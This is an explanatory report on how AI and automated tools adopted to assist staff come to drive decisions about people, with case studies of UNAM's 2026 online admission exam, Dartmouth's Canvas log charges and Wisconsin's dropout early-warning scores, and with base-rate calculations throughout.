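# Mission creep from AI assistance to institutional decisions about people

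## What mission creep is and how an assisting tool becomes evidence

Mission creep is the gradual extension of a tool to purposes beyond those an organisation adopted or tested it for. In *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, Kornweitz gives the example of a company that installs a system to control which workers may enter its grounds, and later uses it to track attendance or detect whether people are wearing face masks. The phrase comes from military affairs. American newspapers began using it in 1993 about the United Nations peacekeeping mission in Somalia, and it has since spread to many other fields.

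Mission creep with AI usually begins when an institution buys or permits a tool to help its staff. The tool may flag odd behaviour during an online exam, score students by their chance of dropping out, or draft a caseworker's notes. Later, a teacher or an official treats its output as grounds for a consequential decision, meaning one that changes someone's education, work, money, liberty, family life or legal position. Often nobody chose this new use or tested the tool for it.

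### Creep or innovation

Scholars usually call the phenomenon function creep. *The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) notes that hundreds of publications a year used the term but that no one had yet written a paper about the concept. It defines function creep as a change in the "proper activity" of a data-processing system that is "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable". The "proper activity" is what the system is supposed to do. The change is transformative because the system ends up doing a different kind of thing, and imperceptible because each step looks like a small extension of what it already does. For example, a gate that records entries already holds workers' arrival times, so using them to measure punctuality seems like a small change, even though the company has moved from guarding a site to judging its workers.

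The word "creep" suggests slowness and stealth, and Koops points out that authors use it pejoratively, mostly without explaining what has gone wrong. On Koops's analysis, a person who calls a change function creep is claiming that something has changed in kind and complaining that nobody held the discussion such a change required.

People extend the uses of tools all the time, and when the results are good we call it innovation. For Koops, a new use is creep, even if it is a good one, when the people responsible have not sufficiently acknowledged the change as a transformation. Kornweitz argues that designers build algorithmic systems to be repurposed, so creep is how these systems normally operate, and treating each case as an aberration implies a control over the technology that nobody has. Some repurposing also exposes harm. Kornweitz's example is the work of Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues,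 who turned a system for scoring patients' health risks into an object of study. They found that it rated Black patients as healthier than equally sick white patients because it used past spending on care as a stand-in for need. Kornweitz also asks who decides what a system's "purpose" is, and answers that it is generally whoever already holds power over the system.

Much of this is right, and it counts against any rule that a tool must always keep to its first use. It is a weaker objection to Koops's test, because documents can often settle whether an institution acknowledged a new use, gave reasons for it and checked that the tool was fit for it, whoever wrote the original statement of purpose. Koops proposes a modest remedy in which those who run a system regularly assess how it functions and, if its use has shifted, either argue why the shift fits the system's purpose or take measures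 to make it acceptable.

Koops's wording needs one adjustment here because it places the change in what the system does. In the cases this report covers, people change how they use the system's output, while the software in an exam hall or a welfare office may run exactly as it did when it was bought.

### How an output gains weight

Staff can rely on a tool to different degrees. At the lightest, the tool drafts text, as when a caseworker asks for a summary of a home visit, corrects it and signs it. A tool can also flag cases, automatically alerting staff that something may be wrong and should be checked. It can rank people, for example by need or risk. It can recommend an outcome, such as a grade or a refusal, which a person may accept or reject. Finally, it can decide, producing an outcome that takes effect unless someone intervenes. At any of these degrees, the output can be a decision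 input, meaning any output that a decision-maker relies on when judging a person, whether or not it settles the matter.

The degrees are less distinct in practice than on paper. Homelessness services in the United States use questionnaires to score how vulnerable households are, and Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025), in *Street-Level AI*, note that such scores "often inform, but do not determine, decisions", because caseworkers keep some discretion. But if a city has twenty flats for three hundred households and a caseworker simply works down the list from the top, the ranking determines who gets a flat. Drafting can also affect decisions. If a summary leaves out a parent's explanation for a missed appointment, the next reader won't know about it.

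Suppliers have tried to set their own limits. The *Usage Policy* of Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, places conditions on recommendations in what it calls high-risk areas, including law, medicine and credit. A qualified person with the authority to change the recommendation must meaningfully review it before anyone passes it on as advice or uses it to carry out a decision, and the individual concerned must be told that AI played a part. Users can follow this rule only if they know when a piece of text has become a recommendation, and mission creep happens largely because they don't notice.

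An assisting tool usually becomes evidence in four steps, which the company gate illustrates. First, the system logs every entry because a log saves the guards work. Second, the company keeps the log but not the circumstances, such as the card reader failing in heavy rain. Third, months later, a manager who has never stood at the gate finds fourteen late arrivals in a worker's file and reads them as evidence of poor timekeeping. Fourth, the worker has to prove that they were at their desk at nine on a particular Tuesday in March. All this can happen without anyone deciding that the gate should measure punctuality. The fourth step does the most harm because the person with the least access to the system has to explain its mistakes.

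Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should have led people to reject it, makes each of these steps easier. It leads to errors of commission, in which people follow a wrong output, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the machine raised no alert. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring, takes this distinction from the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues. Researchers first described the bias in aviation, before chatbots existed. Fluent, confident prose may well make it worse, though *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no study that had tested this directly.

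### Error rates and base rates

How much weight an output deserves depends on how often the tool is wrong, which can be measured for some tools. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers build and test a system made for one task. They take examples with known correct answers, train the system on some of them, and count its mistakes on the rest. The test has an obvious target and a bounded set of inputs, and another team with the same data can repeat it. An AI-text detector, a classifier that estimates whether a language model wrote a text, is one such system. It has a stated use and a measurable error rate, though the rate holds only for writing like that in the test.

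Even a sound error rate is easy to misread. The false positive rate is the share of innocent cases that a tool wrongly flags. Someone holding a flagged essay needs a different figure, the precision, which is the share of flagged cases that are truly what the flag says they are. To get from one to the other takes the base rate, the share of true cases among everything the tool examines. If s is the detection rate (the share of true cases that the tool catches), f the false positive rate and p the base rate, then

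precision = s·p / (s·p + f·(1−p))

The numerator is the fraction of all cases that are both true and flagged. The denominator adds the fraction that are innocent but flagged.

Suppose a university runs 10,000 essays through a detector that catches 80% of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. If 5% of the essays are AI-written, the detector catches 400 of those 500 and wrongly flags 95 of the 9,500 honest essays. If only 1% are AI-written, it catches 80 and wrongly flags 99, so most of the students it flags have done nothing wrong.

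| Share of essays written by AI | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,000 | 50 | 99% |
| 5% | 400 | 95 | 81% |
| 1% | 80 | 99 | 45% |

The detector and its 1% false positive rate are the same in every row. A supplier can truthfully advertise that rate, but a disciplinary panel misunderstands it if it takes the rate to mean that a flagged essay is 99% certain to be AI-written. With these figures, a flag is more likely to be wrong than right when fewer than about one essay in 81 is AI-written.

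When mission creep widens a tool's use, it tends to lower the base rate. A lecturer who checks only essays that already look suspicious may be working near the top row of the table. If the university then scans every submission, it moves towards the bottom row, and the flags lose much of their value as evidence even though the software is unchanged. The university will seldom know which row it is in, because nobody has an independent count of how many students cheated.

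### Why a chat assistant is harder to check

A general chat assistant is a chatbot built on a large language model and sold for open-ended use, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Copilot. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines the wider class of general-purpose AI by its ability to perform many tasks rather than specialise in one. That versatility makes these products useful, but it also removes the conditions that made the detector testable. Developers train the underlying model on broad objectives such as predicting the next word, so, as Wang and colleagues argue, there is no clear target to test it against. Evaluators instead measure general abilities like reasoning, and those scores are a poor guide to how the model will do on a particular job in a particular office. A teacher who pastes in an essay and asks whether a student wrote it is using a tool for which no one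 has measured s or f.

A model's judgment can also change when the same request is reworded. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested 25 models on 880 items, with each request worded in two equivalent ways. It also repeated the identical wording to separate the effect of phrasing from the model's ordinary randomness. When rating the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 gave the same rating 92% of the time on an exact repeat and 74% of the time after rewording. When judging whether a statement was factually correct, yes or no, it gave the same answer 99% and 96% of the time. Across the models whose results were steady enough to interpret, rewording reduced agreement by about 18 percentage points on the ratings and 6 on the factual questions. Some models did better, such as Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, which lost 6 points on the ratings. The models were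 judging short texts, not people, but what a teacher asks for is much closer to a mark out of five than to a yes or no about a fact.

Smaller experiments support the same conclusion. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two equivalent prompts led to different majority verdicts in 5 of 20 cases. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) describes a more demanding test in which 15 models answered questions about the ordinary meaning of words in 138 scenarios. The model gave the same judgment under every version of the question in only 9 of the 2,070 pairings of model and scenario. Some versions used negations, which also confuse people, so that figure overstates the effect of rephrasing alone.

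A model can give different answers to the same question, even when it is worded identically. For *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025), researchers asked three models 500 legal questions, repeating each question 20 times, and found the models unstable on about 11%, 43% and 50% of the questions. A legal expert then read pairs of answers in which the same model had found for opposite parties, and judged none of the legal analysis unsound. This is perhaps the most troubling of these results for anyone who relies on human review, in which a person checks an output before anything happens to the individual concerned. A reviewer who sees one well-argued answer cannot tell whether the next run would have argued just as well for the other side.

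Instability of this kind can decide who on a waiting list gets help. In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel and colleagues had two models rank homeless households in St. Louis from their real questionnaire answers, and ran the procedure twice. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, agreement between the two runs was 0.13 to 0.25 for one model and 0.03 to 0.48 for the other. The researchers used small models that were already old because they would not send confidential records to an outside company, so the results are weak evidence about the best current systems.

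*Can LLMs Rank?*, a follow-up by Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), examined a different fault, in which a model puts household A ahead of B, B ahead of C, and C ahead of A. No list can satisfy all three judgments, so a family's place depends on how the ranking software happens to break the circle. Of the three models in the study, Llama contradicted itself least within a run, while Qwen came closest to repeating its own ranking across runs, so a model that passes one check may not pass the other. Neither check would catch a model whose bias is perfectly consistent.

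An institution could still, in principle, test a chat assistant. *The Coin Flip Judge?* treats the judge as a model paired with a prompt, and an institution could fix both, choose one task, and count the errors on cases whose answers it knows. It would then have something close to a purpose-built classifier, with a false positive rate to put into the formula. A staff member who types their own question into a chat window has not done this testing, so they have no such rate to use.

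They cannot rely on the supplier's assurance either. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover individual users outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, do not warrant that its services are fit for a particular purpose. The terms also forbid using output about a person for educational, employment, housing, legal or other important decisions about them. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) are looser. They prohibit automating high-stakes actions in such areas "without human review", which leaves room for the same use with a reviewer. Businesses and developers sign separate terms, so whether a teacher may ask ChatGPT to help judge a student can depend on which account the teacher uses.

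## Remote exam proctoring and the UNAM admission exam of 2026

Remote proctoring is the supervision of an exam that candidates take at home on their own computers. Universities adopted it widely in 2020, when the pandemic closed exam halls. Staff can watch every candidate by video, but supervising thousands of candidates this way takes many people, so suppliers added software that flags suspicious moments for a person to review. In principle, the software only flags, and a member of staff makes the judgment.

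### How the software makes a flag

Remote proctoring systems collect data from the candidate's own computer. A webcam films the face and sometimes the room, a microphone picks up sound, and a locked browser stops the candidate from opening other programs or web pages. Some products also record the screen and the keyboard. The National Autonomous University of Mexico (UNAM), the country's largest, used such a system for its undergraduate entrance exam in 2026. The system monitored the camera, the microphone and keyboard use throughout the three-hour exam, according to OPE-IISUE's *Dossier Proceso de Admisión a la UNAM, 2026* (2026), a collection of essays by education researchers at the university.

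Software then turns the recording into a list of events. In a typical design, one model counts the faces in each frame of video, another estimates which way the head or eyes are pointing, and an audio model listens for speech. The software logs an event when a measurement crosses a set threshold. For example, it logs an absence if it finds no face for some number of seconds, and a second person if it finds two faces. A stricter threshold catches more cheats but also flags more people who have only dropped a pencil. The reviewer receives the list of events with their times, usually with the matching video.

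None of these events is cheating. A candidate who stares at the ceiling while working out a sum produces the same event as one who is reading notes pinned above the screen. UNAM's 2026 instructions required candidates to clear the background of pictures, dolls and images of people, because the AI looks for possible companions. The advice is sensible, but in giving it UNAM also acknowledged that a poster on a bedroom wall could set off a flag.

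Jonathan Girón, a contributor to the OPE-IISUE dossier, cites research in which face verification failed more often on dark-skinned faces and on women, and warns that an algorithm may classify the ordinary movements of neurodivergent students as suspicious. Robin Pocornie, a Black student at VU Amsterdam, took exams during the pandemic with software from the company Proctorio. She said that it kept failing to find her face, and that she got through only by shining a lamp on herself. In 2022 she filed a discrimination complaint with the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which rules on such cases but cannot enforce its rulings.

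In an interim ruling in December 2022, the Institute held that Pocornie had shown enough to raise a presumption of racial discrimination, which VU then had to disprove. In its final ruling, in October 2023, it held that VU had rebutted the presumption about the software but had discriminated by handling her complaint carelessly. Neither ruling settled whether face detection works equally well for everyone, though people have cited each as if it did. The final ruling decided what the evidence showed about one student's exams. The interim ruling is more interesting for mission creep because it put the burden of explaining the system on the institution that had bought it and held its records, rather than on a student who couldn't audit a face detector from home.

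### UNAM moves its exam online

UNAM admits roughly half of its new undergraduates from its own high schools. Everyone else competes in an exam of 120 multiple-choice questions, and in most years the university turns away between 80% and 90% of them. Until 2025 candidates sat the exam in person. *A top Mexican university used AI to prevent exam cheating* (Torres, 2026) describes one candidate, Daniel Fernando García Velázquez, who had travelled 400 km from Veracruz to Mexico City for each of his first three attempts. UNAM publicly argued that moving the exam online would spare people like him the journey. That's a good argument, though Girón points out that fewer than half of Mexican homes have a computer.

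In 2025 UNAM piloted digital exams for its high schools and distance education before extending them to its in-person degrees, which had more than 48,000 places in 133 programmes, El Cronista reported. An expert commission that UNAM later appointed found that the university had not evaluated statistical anomalies in the 2025 exam for its open and distance programmes before it extended the format, according to Toribio (2026), in *UNAM ignoró alertas en examen previo y llevó la prueba en línea*, a report for the newspaper Excélsior.

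UNAM signed its contract with Territorium Life, a Mexican education-technology company, on 23 March 2026, two months before the first sitting. Hernández (2026) reports in *Compromiso con la transparencia y la rendición de cuentas* that the university paid 264.31 pesos per candidate including tax, or about 41.9 million pesos for 158,558 degree candidates. The university also used the company for its high-school entrance exam.

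The product was Territorium's EdTest.AI. The company's 2024 brochure describes continuous facial recognition to detect anomalies, a locked browser, a recording of each session and a live link between the candidate and a remote supervisor. It advertises cost savings of up to 46%, and its showcase customer is Mexico's National Polytechnic Institute, where more than 40,000 candidates sat an admission exam in a single shift. The brochure gives no detection rate or false positive rate.

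UNAM was open about using the proctoring software in a consequential decision. Its instructions list twelve kinds of conduct for which the university could block or cancel an exam. Some are plainly cheating, such as sending someone else to take the exam or photographing the questions. Others are things the software can detect and that an honest person might do: covering part of the face with a hand or hair, reading a question aloud, or repeatedly looking away from the screen in a way that raises suspicion. The list also includes a faulty camera or microphone, and candidates were responsible for checking their equipment beforehand. UNAM could cancel an exam even after the student had enrolled and started classes.

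The university tells candidates at the start of the list that it *may* block or cancel an exam for such conduct, but at the end that it *will* treat their participation as cancelled. A candidate who glanced at the window too often could reasonably have wondered whether cancellation was discretionary or automatic.

### From a flag to an annulled exam

Tec de Monterrey's *Online Admission Exams*, an opinion piece by the writer Andrés García Barrios, describes how people reviewed the software's flags at UNAM in two stages. Supervisors working for the company decided which incidents to refer to panels of UNAM staff, and only those panels could annul an exam. This fits the university's own instructions, which allowed only authorised admissions office staff to verify the recordings. The piece puts the staffing at one supervisor for every 150 candidates and the annulments at about 3,200 of nearly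 159,000 exams, or 2%. Candidates whose exams UNAM annulled received the evidence against them.

With one supervisor for every 150 candidates, a supervisor who did nothing but watch them in turn for the full three hours could give each one 72 seconds. The supervisors can therefore hardly have worked as ordinary invigilators. They were sorting through what the software flagged, and a candidate who set off no flag probably went unwatched by a person for most of the exam.

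UNAM's general counsel, Hugo Concha Cantú, firmly defended the annulments, telling reporters that the university cancels exams because it has evidence, not "por mera presunción" (on mere presumption), and that a system sends alerts while staff decide whether to cancel. Going by the documents, this is a fair description of the design, since a panel had a recording to watch and not just a score. Daniel Trejo, a specialist interviewed in *Examen en línea de la UNAM enfrenta “laguna jurídica” tras cancelaciones* (Toribio, 2026), argued that no algorithm can justify cancelling an exam by itself, without a human review that others can verify. He and Concha Cantú agree about who should decide, but differ over whether outsiders should have to trust the university's decision without being able to check it.

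Trejo has the stronger argument on that point. Girón observed in August 2026 that the public did not know the thresholds for raising an alert, how many admissions staff sat at the final stage, or how they worked. The number of flags is also missing, and it would be the most useful figure. If the software raised 4,000 flags and the panels upheld 3,200, either the flags were precise or the panels deferred to the software. If it raised 60,000 and the panels upheld the same 3,200, either the panels correctly rejected most of the flags or many applicants who cheated were not caught.

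For an older exam both numbers exist. California held its bar exam, the licensing test for lawyers, remotely in October 2020, using software from the company ExamSoft. The software flagged 3,190 candidates, more than a third of those who sat the exam. After reviewing the cases, the State Bar of California found 47 of them implicated in violations. That is

47 / 3,190 ≈ 1.5%

so about 98.5% of the flags led nowhere. Critics of proctoring often quote the figure as an error rate, and as a measure of how little a flag alone was worth in that exam it is damning. A bar examiner who had acted on the flags without review would have accused some 3,100 people whom the review cleared.

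Reviewers cleared candidates when they did not find sufficient evidence of cheating in the video, but some of those candidates may have cheated off camera. The 1.5% is the precision of the flags only if the reviewers were right every time. It is not a false positive rate, and it excludes the majority of candidates, who were not flagged.

### The rise in scores

At UNAM, the trouble came from candidates whose exams the university had accepted as valid. In mid-July 2026 it published the results and the data behind them. A couple of social media users soon plotted the scores against those from earlier years and found that they had shifted upward. The *Recomendación de la Comisión Técnica*, published in the university's official newspaper, Gaceta UNAM, sets out what the commission of experts then confirmed.

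| Correct answers out of 120 | 2021–2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 or more | 3.5% of candidates | 16.3% |
| 110 or more | about 0.9% | 5.5% |

At the old rate, about 5,500 of the 158,558 candidates would have had 100 or more correct answers, compared with about 25,800 at the new rate. The difference, a little over 20,000, is more than six times the number of exams UNAM annulled.

Those 20,000 candidates cannot all be counted as cheats. Some might have done better because they took the exam at home and did not have to travel overnight. The exam itself may also have been at fault. Toribio (2026) obtained a technical report, covered in *UNAM destapa su caja negra de examen 2026; informe técnico de admisión*, that described evaluation tables dating from 2011 and question sets put together at the last minute. Still, a fivefold rise after five nearly flat years is far more than the comfort of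 testing at home is likely to explain.

García Barrios also reports a sharp increase in scores below 30, including zeros. Because different groups sat the exam on different dates, experts suspected that some people had registered only to see the questions and pass them on to others. Webcam monitoring, even with perfect face detection, would not catch a candidate who had memorised leaked answers, because that candidate would look at the screen, keep quiet and touch nothing forbidden. At the start of August the commission did not yet know whether it was dealing with fraud, hacking or a platform failure, as Toribio reported in *Comisión Técnica de la UNAM no sabe aún qué pasó* (2026).

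The commission recommended a second exam, in person and under human supervision, for everyone UNAM had selected and for anyone else whose score reached the lowest mark that had won a place on their course since 2021. That came to about 58,000 people. Places would then depend on the results of this control exam. The commission stressed that the measure did not presume misconduct by any particular candidate.

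Gaceta UNAM's *El Examen de Control Presencial se aplicará* (2026) announced sittings between 12 and 19 August in Mexico City, León, Oaxaca and Tijuana. Candidates worked on computers with no internet connection while proctors walked around the room. García Barrios puts absences at 37%, which would be about 21,000 people. UNAM released the results on 28 August, according to Gaceta UNAM's *Se dan a conocer los resultados del Examen de Control Presencial* (2026).

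Some of the 37% surely cheated and lost their nerve, but others may have had honest reasons to miss the control exam. It required the journey that the online exam had removed, at a few days' notice and in the week when term was due to begin, and some candidates had places elsewhere by then. A fair comparison would set each candidate's two scores against each other and allow for the marks that honest people gain or lose between sittings.

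Candidates whose improbable scores had passed without a flag could go to León or Tijuana and prove them by taking the control exam. Those whom the panels had already disqualified could not take it, including people whose exams UNAM had annulled for repeatedly looking away. If any of the 3,200 annulments were mistaken, a good score on the control exam would have been the best evidence of the mistake.

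### What a missing flag is worth

Before the scandal, UNAM treated an exam with no flag as valid. It never announced that a missing flag proved honesty, and Concha Cantú pointed out that the original call for candidates provided for a verification exam. In practice, though, the university ranked the unflagged candidates by score, published the list of those selected and prepared to enrol them. *UNAM mantuvo examen pese a hallar trampas; irregularidades en prueba online* (Toribio, 2026) reports that officials had detected anomalies from the first days of the exam but carried on, and that 49 days of delays and inconsistencies followed. The lack of a flag was therefore an input to admission decisions, and for the great majority of candidates it was the only information the proctoring system contributed.

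How much it should count for depends on the detection rate. With the symbols used earlier, where s is the detection rate, f the false positive rate and p the share of candidates who cheat, the chance that an unflagged candidate cheated is

(1−s)·p / ((1−s)·p + (1−f)·(1−p))

The numerator is the fraction of all candidates who cheated and were not flagged. The denominator adds the fraction who were honest and were not flagged. Suppose 10% of candidates cheat and the software flags 1% of honest candidates.

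| Share of cheats the software flags | Chance that an unflagged candidate cheated |
|---|---|
| 80% | 2.2% |
| 20% | 8.2% |
| 0% | 10.1% |

A clean record is meaningful evidence of honesty only if detection is good. When detection is poor, the chance of cheating stays close to the 10% that applied before monitoring. Without a value for s, nobody can tell which row describes the exam.

An experiment at the University of Twente in the Netherlands had already given reason to fear the bottom row. For *On the Efficacy of Online Proctoring using Proctorio* (2021), Laura Bergmans and colleagues had 30 computer science students take a test under Proctorio, the software that VU Amsterdam used. They told six students to cheat in ways they chose themselves, and five others to act nervously while answering honestly. Proctorio flagged none of the six, and a human who checked the recordings independently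 caught one. The researchers compared the software to a placebo, since most of the students believed that proctoring would deter cheating whether or not it could detect any.

With only six cheaters, the result does not show that the true detection rate is zero, because software that caught 40% of cheaters would still miss all six about one time in twenty. The cheaters were also computing students, who were better equipped than most to beat the system, and UNAM bought a different product. But the experiment more or less rules out a detection rate high enough for an exam board to stop worrying about cheating. It also needed few resources, and UNAM could have asked a few dozen volunteers to cheat during the week of practice exams it ran in May 2026.

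The scores allow only a crude guess at the share of cheaters UNAM caught. If half of the 20,000 surplus high scores came from cheating, and every annulment was correct, the process caught about 3,200 of 13,200 cheaters, or 24%. The true figure could be well below that if many people cheated and still scored under 100, or well above it if an easier exam explains more of the surplus.

After the scores were published, UNAM suspended enrolment for everyone, including applicants who had not been flagged. Until then, the absence of a flag had been enough to clear an applicant. Nobody had measured, before or after the change, how reliably a missing flag indicated that an applicant had not cheated. García Velázquez had travelled to Mexico City to take the online exam and scored 94, enough for a place in communication and journalism. Nobody suspected him of cheating, but at the beginning of August,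 eight days before term, he still did not know whether he had a place.

### The commission's report and the two defences

The commission's final report explains why no such measurement existed. *UNAM puso su examen de ingreso bajo vigilancia de la IA* (Toribio, 2026) reports that the university had set no metrics for the AI's effectiveness, and that the admissions office had not consulted UNAM's own computing specialists before it hired Territorium Life. The omission was avoidable, since UNAM teaches computer science to thousands of students and people who could have designed a trial worked on the same campus. Gabriela Arévalo notes in the OPE-IISUE dossier that the university set up a council to coordinate its use of AI only in May 2026, when the contract was two months old.

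Several facts count in UNAM's favour, in addition to the general counsel's point about evidence. The remote exam was meant to spare poor families the cost of travel. The university described its AI from the start as a support for human monitors. It published the results in enough detail for outsiders to find the anomaly, and Girón gives it credit for that. It apologised, charged nothing for the control exam, ended the contract early and announced three audits, including one by Mexico's federal audit office and a technical one whose terms it would agree with the company. "We have no interest in protecting the company," Concha Cantú said, adding that the university did not intend to accuse anyone without evidence either.

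All of this is evidence of good faith, but it does not rebut the commission's finding, because human monitors who see mainly what the software selects will mostly miss what it doesn't select. Arévalo makes the related complaint that someone should have compared the results with those of earlier years before publication. That check needed no AI and no access to Territorium's code, and amateurs did it within hours or days.

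The defense of Territorium rests on its sales material and on how the contract divided the work. The company promised locked browsers, identity checks, recordings and reports of anomalies, and it offered to run exams using question banks supplied by the client. It did not decide who had cheated. If the high scores came mainly from questions that leaked or that UNAM reused too often, the proctoring may have worked roughly as Territorium described without being able to prevent them. The final report gives this explanation some support because it lists overexposed questions along with security failures.

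However, the security failures count against the company, and its secrecy makes the defence difficult to test. Girón quotes the position that the platform is Territorium Life's exclusive intellectual property, protected by copyright. Copyright may justify withholding source code, but it is a poor reason for a public university not to know how many flags the system raised, at what thresholds, and how many of them the university's own panels rejected.

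UNAM has returned to in-person entrance exams for now. Gaceta UNAM's *Informe final y primeras medidas* (2026) announced on 7 September that the exam would stay in person, as the safest method, while a permanent coordinating body, advised by a technical committee, revises the admission process.

### Drift at UNAM and at Dartmouth

UNAM's use of the system involved mission creep in two ways. The university used an exam format it had piloted on other programmes to fill its most competitive places, without anyone evaluating the pilot's anomalies. A system bought to catch misconduct also came to serve as evidence that the scores of everyone it did not catch were valid, although nobody had chosen or tested it for that purpose. Flags could lead to annulment from the day the university published its rules, and every candidate had to accept those rules to register, so that use was not mission creep,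 even if one thinks the rules harsh. California's flags were similar, since the State Bar collected them in order to investigate candidates.

Dartmouth's medical school in New Hampshire provided a purer example in 2021, because the evidence came from no proctoring flag but from the activity log of Canvas, the platform where the school posted course material. *Online Cheating Charges Upend Dartmouth Medical School*, by Natasha Singer and Aaron Krolik, described the case in The New York Times that May. Students took their exams at home on a device locked by ExamSoft's software, and the school required them to keep a second device nearby as a backup. After a faculty member reported possible cheating, the school suspected that some students had used the backup to look things up. Its technology staff searched Canvas records for exams taken since the previous autumn, looking for course pages that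 a student's account had opened during an exam. The school charged 17 students.

A teaching platform logs page visits so that it can run and so that teachers can see whether students are using the material. Nobody designed those logs to establish what a person was doing at a given minute. The reporters examined Canvas's code and found that devices could generate this activity with nobody using them. A phone or laptop that is still signed in can refresh a page while it lies in a bag, and the log records a visit by the student's account.

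The case closely followed the pattern of the company gate. A routine record lost its context and, months later, became the basis for an accusation. Several students told the newspaper that they had less than 48 hours to respond to the charges and a couple of minutes to speak at their hearings. To defend themselves, they had to explain the background behaviour of software they had not written.

In its defence, the school said it had looked for revealing patterns, such as a visit to a page on the subject of an exam question, and had dropped cases where the data was too weak to support a charge. It dismissed seven of the 17 cases, and in at least one of those, administrators accepted that automated processes had probably created the activity. The other ten students received penalties ranging from failed courses to expulsion. A reviewer with a proctoring video can watch what the candidate did,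 but the Dartmouth committee had only log entries to judge by in all 17 cases. In June 2021 the dean dropped all the charges and apologised.

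## Student-success scores in Wisconsin, Nevada and at Mount St. Mary's

An early-warning score estimates the chance that a student will fail, drop out or not graduate, unlike a proctoring flag, which concerns something a student may already have done. Schools and universities calculate these scores so that staff can offer help in time. Some systems use simple rules, such as an alert when a student's average falls below a set mark, while others use machine learning. In a federal survey, just over half of the American public schools that responded had some kind of early-warning system by 2015.

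### How Wisconsin built its score

Wisconsin's Department of Public Instruction launched its Dropout Early Warning System in 2012. At the start of each school year it posted a score for every middle-school pupil on a website for school staff. Counsellors mainly used the scores to decide which pupils to see first when a new class entered high school. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) describes how the system worked and tests it on nearly a decade of the state's data.

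To score the eighth-graders of 2020–21, who were about 13 years old, the department used records of pupils who had been in eighth grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16, because it knew whether they had graduated on time. Each record also held more than 40 variables, including test scores, attendance, disciplinary history, race, gender, family income and the size of the school. A learning program built many decision trees, which repeatedly split pupils by questions such as whether their attendance was below a certain level, to find combinations associated with graduating or not. For each current pupil, the trees produced an estimated probability, between 0 and 1, of finishing high school within four years.

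The department converted this number into a risk label using a cut-off of 0.785, with a margin of about 0.03 on either side. Pupils below roughly 0.755 were high risk, those above 0.815 were low risk, and those in between were moderate. About 11% of pupils were high risk and 6% were moderate. The department had chosen 0.785 to get a suitable number of pupils into each category, so the label partly reflects how many children the schools could attend to.

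### How often the label was right

Perdomo and colleagues followed about 215,000 eighth-graders to the end of high school. Nearly 97% of the low-risk pupils graduated on time, compared with 83% of the moderate group and just under 70% of the high-risk group, so the system sorted pupils well. But as a forecast that a pupil would not graduate on time, the "high risk" label would have been correct for only a little over 30% of the pupils who received it. In a grade of 65,000 pupils, the department would have labelled about 7,150 as high risk, and around 5,000 of them would have graduated on time.

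The raw scores were even less reliable as probabilities. About 80% of white pupils with a score of about 0.35 graduated on time, as did about 80% of non-white pupils with a score of about 0.6. A counsellor who started with the lowest scores would therefore have reached the white pupils first, although both groups were at equal risk.

Todd Feathers reported a different racial disparity in *False Alarm*, an investigation for the news site The Markup in April 2023. The department's analysis in 2021 had found that the false alarm rate was 42 percentage points higher for Black pupils than for white ones, and the department had not told the schools. PBS Wisconsin quoted the department's defence that the system uses the past to predict the future "in order to change course in the present". On this view, the department wants its predictions to prove wrong, because each wrong prediction may mean that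 somebody helped the pupil.

Perdomo and colleagues found the scores more accurate for non-white pupils. Despite the apparent conflict, this is compatible with the department's finding if the department's figure is a false positive rate, which here means the share of on-time graduates labelled high risk. The table combines Wisconsin's 2019–20 graduation rates, about 75% for Black pupils and 94% for white pupils, with invented numbers of flags.

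| Per 1,000 pupils | Black pupils | White pupils |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate on time | 750 | 940 |
| Labelled high risk | 400 | 50 |
| Labelled high risk and do not graduate on time | 160 | 15 |
| Precision | 40% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 32% | 4% |

In this example the label is right more often for Black pupils, yet a Black pupil who is going to graduate is about eight times as likely to be given it. That may do little harm if the label brings a tutor, but if it lowers a teacher's expectations, it has needlessly harmed nearly a third of the Black graduates.

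### Whether the label helped

Perdomo and colleagues tested whether the label helped pupils by comparing those just either side of the cut-off. A pupil with a score of 0.750 and one with 0.760 are practically alike, but the first was labelled high risk and the second moderate. If pupils just below the cut-off graduate more often than those just above it, the label and whatever help it triggered are the likely cause.

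Among 1,888 pupils close to that line, the high-risk label raised on-time graduation by an estimated 5 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval ran from −2 to 12, so the true effect could be slight harm, nothing or a large benefit. The comparison covered only districts that logged in at least once a year, so schools that never looked are unlikely to explain the uncertain result. It also applies only to pupils near the line, and the most troubled pupils were well below it.

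The result may have been weak partly because schools had little guidance on using the scores. The department advised them to deal with high-risk pupils first but, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), never prescribed how to act on the scores or systematically recorded what schools did. A trial elsewhere was slightly more encouraging. Researchers randomly assigned 73 schools in three Midwestern states to adopt an early-warning system or continue without one. After a year, the schools with the system had slightly less chronic absence and, according to *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023), fewer failed courses. Suspensions and low grade averages did not change.

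Perdomo and colleagues asked whether Wisconsin needed individual scores. They trained one model on every variable and another only on facts about schools and districts, such as size, budget and average test results. The on-time graduation rate was 61% among the 11% of pupils the full model rated riskiest, and 68% among the 11% the school-level model rated riskiest. Both groups had plenty of room to improve. If help adds 5 percentage points to the chances of any pupil who is not already nearly certain to graduate, giving it to either group would produce about 360 more graduates in a grade of 65,000.

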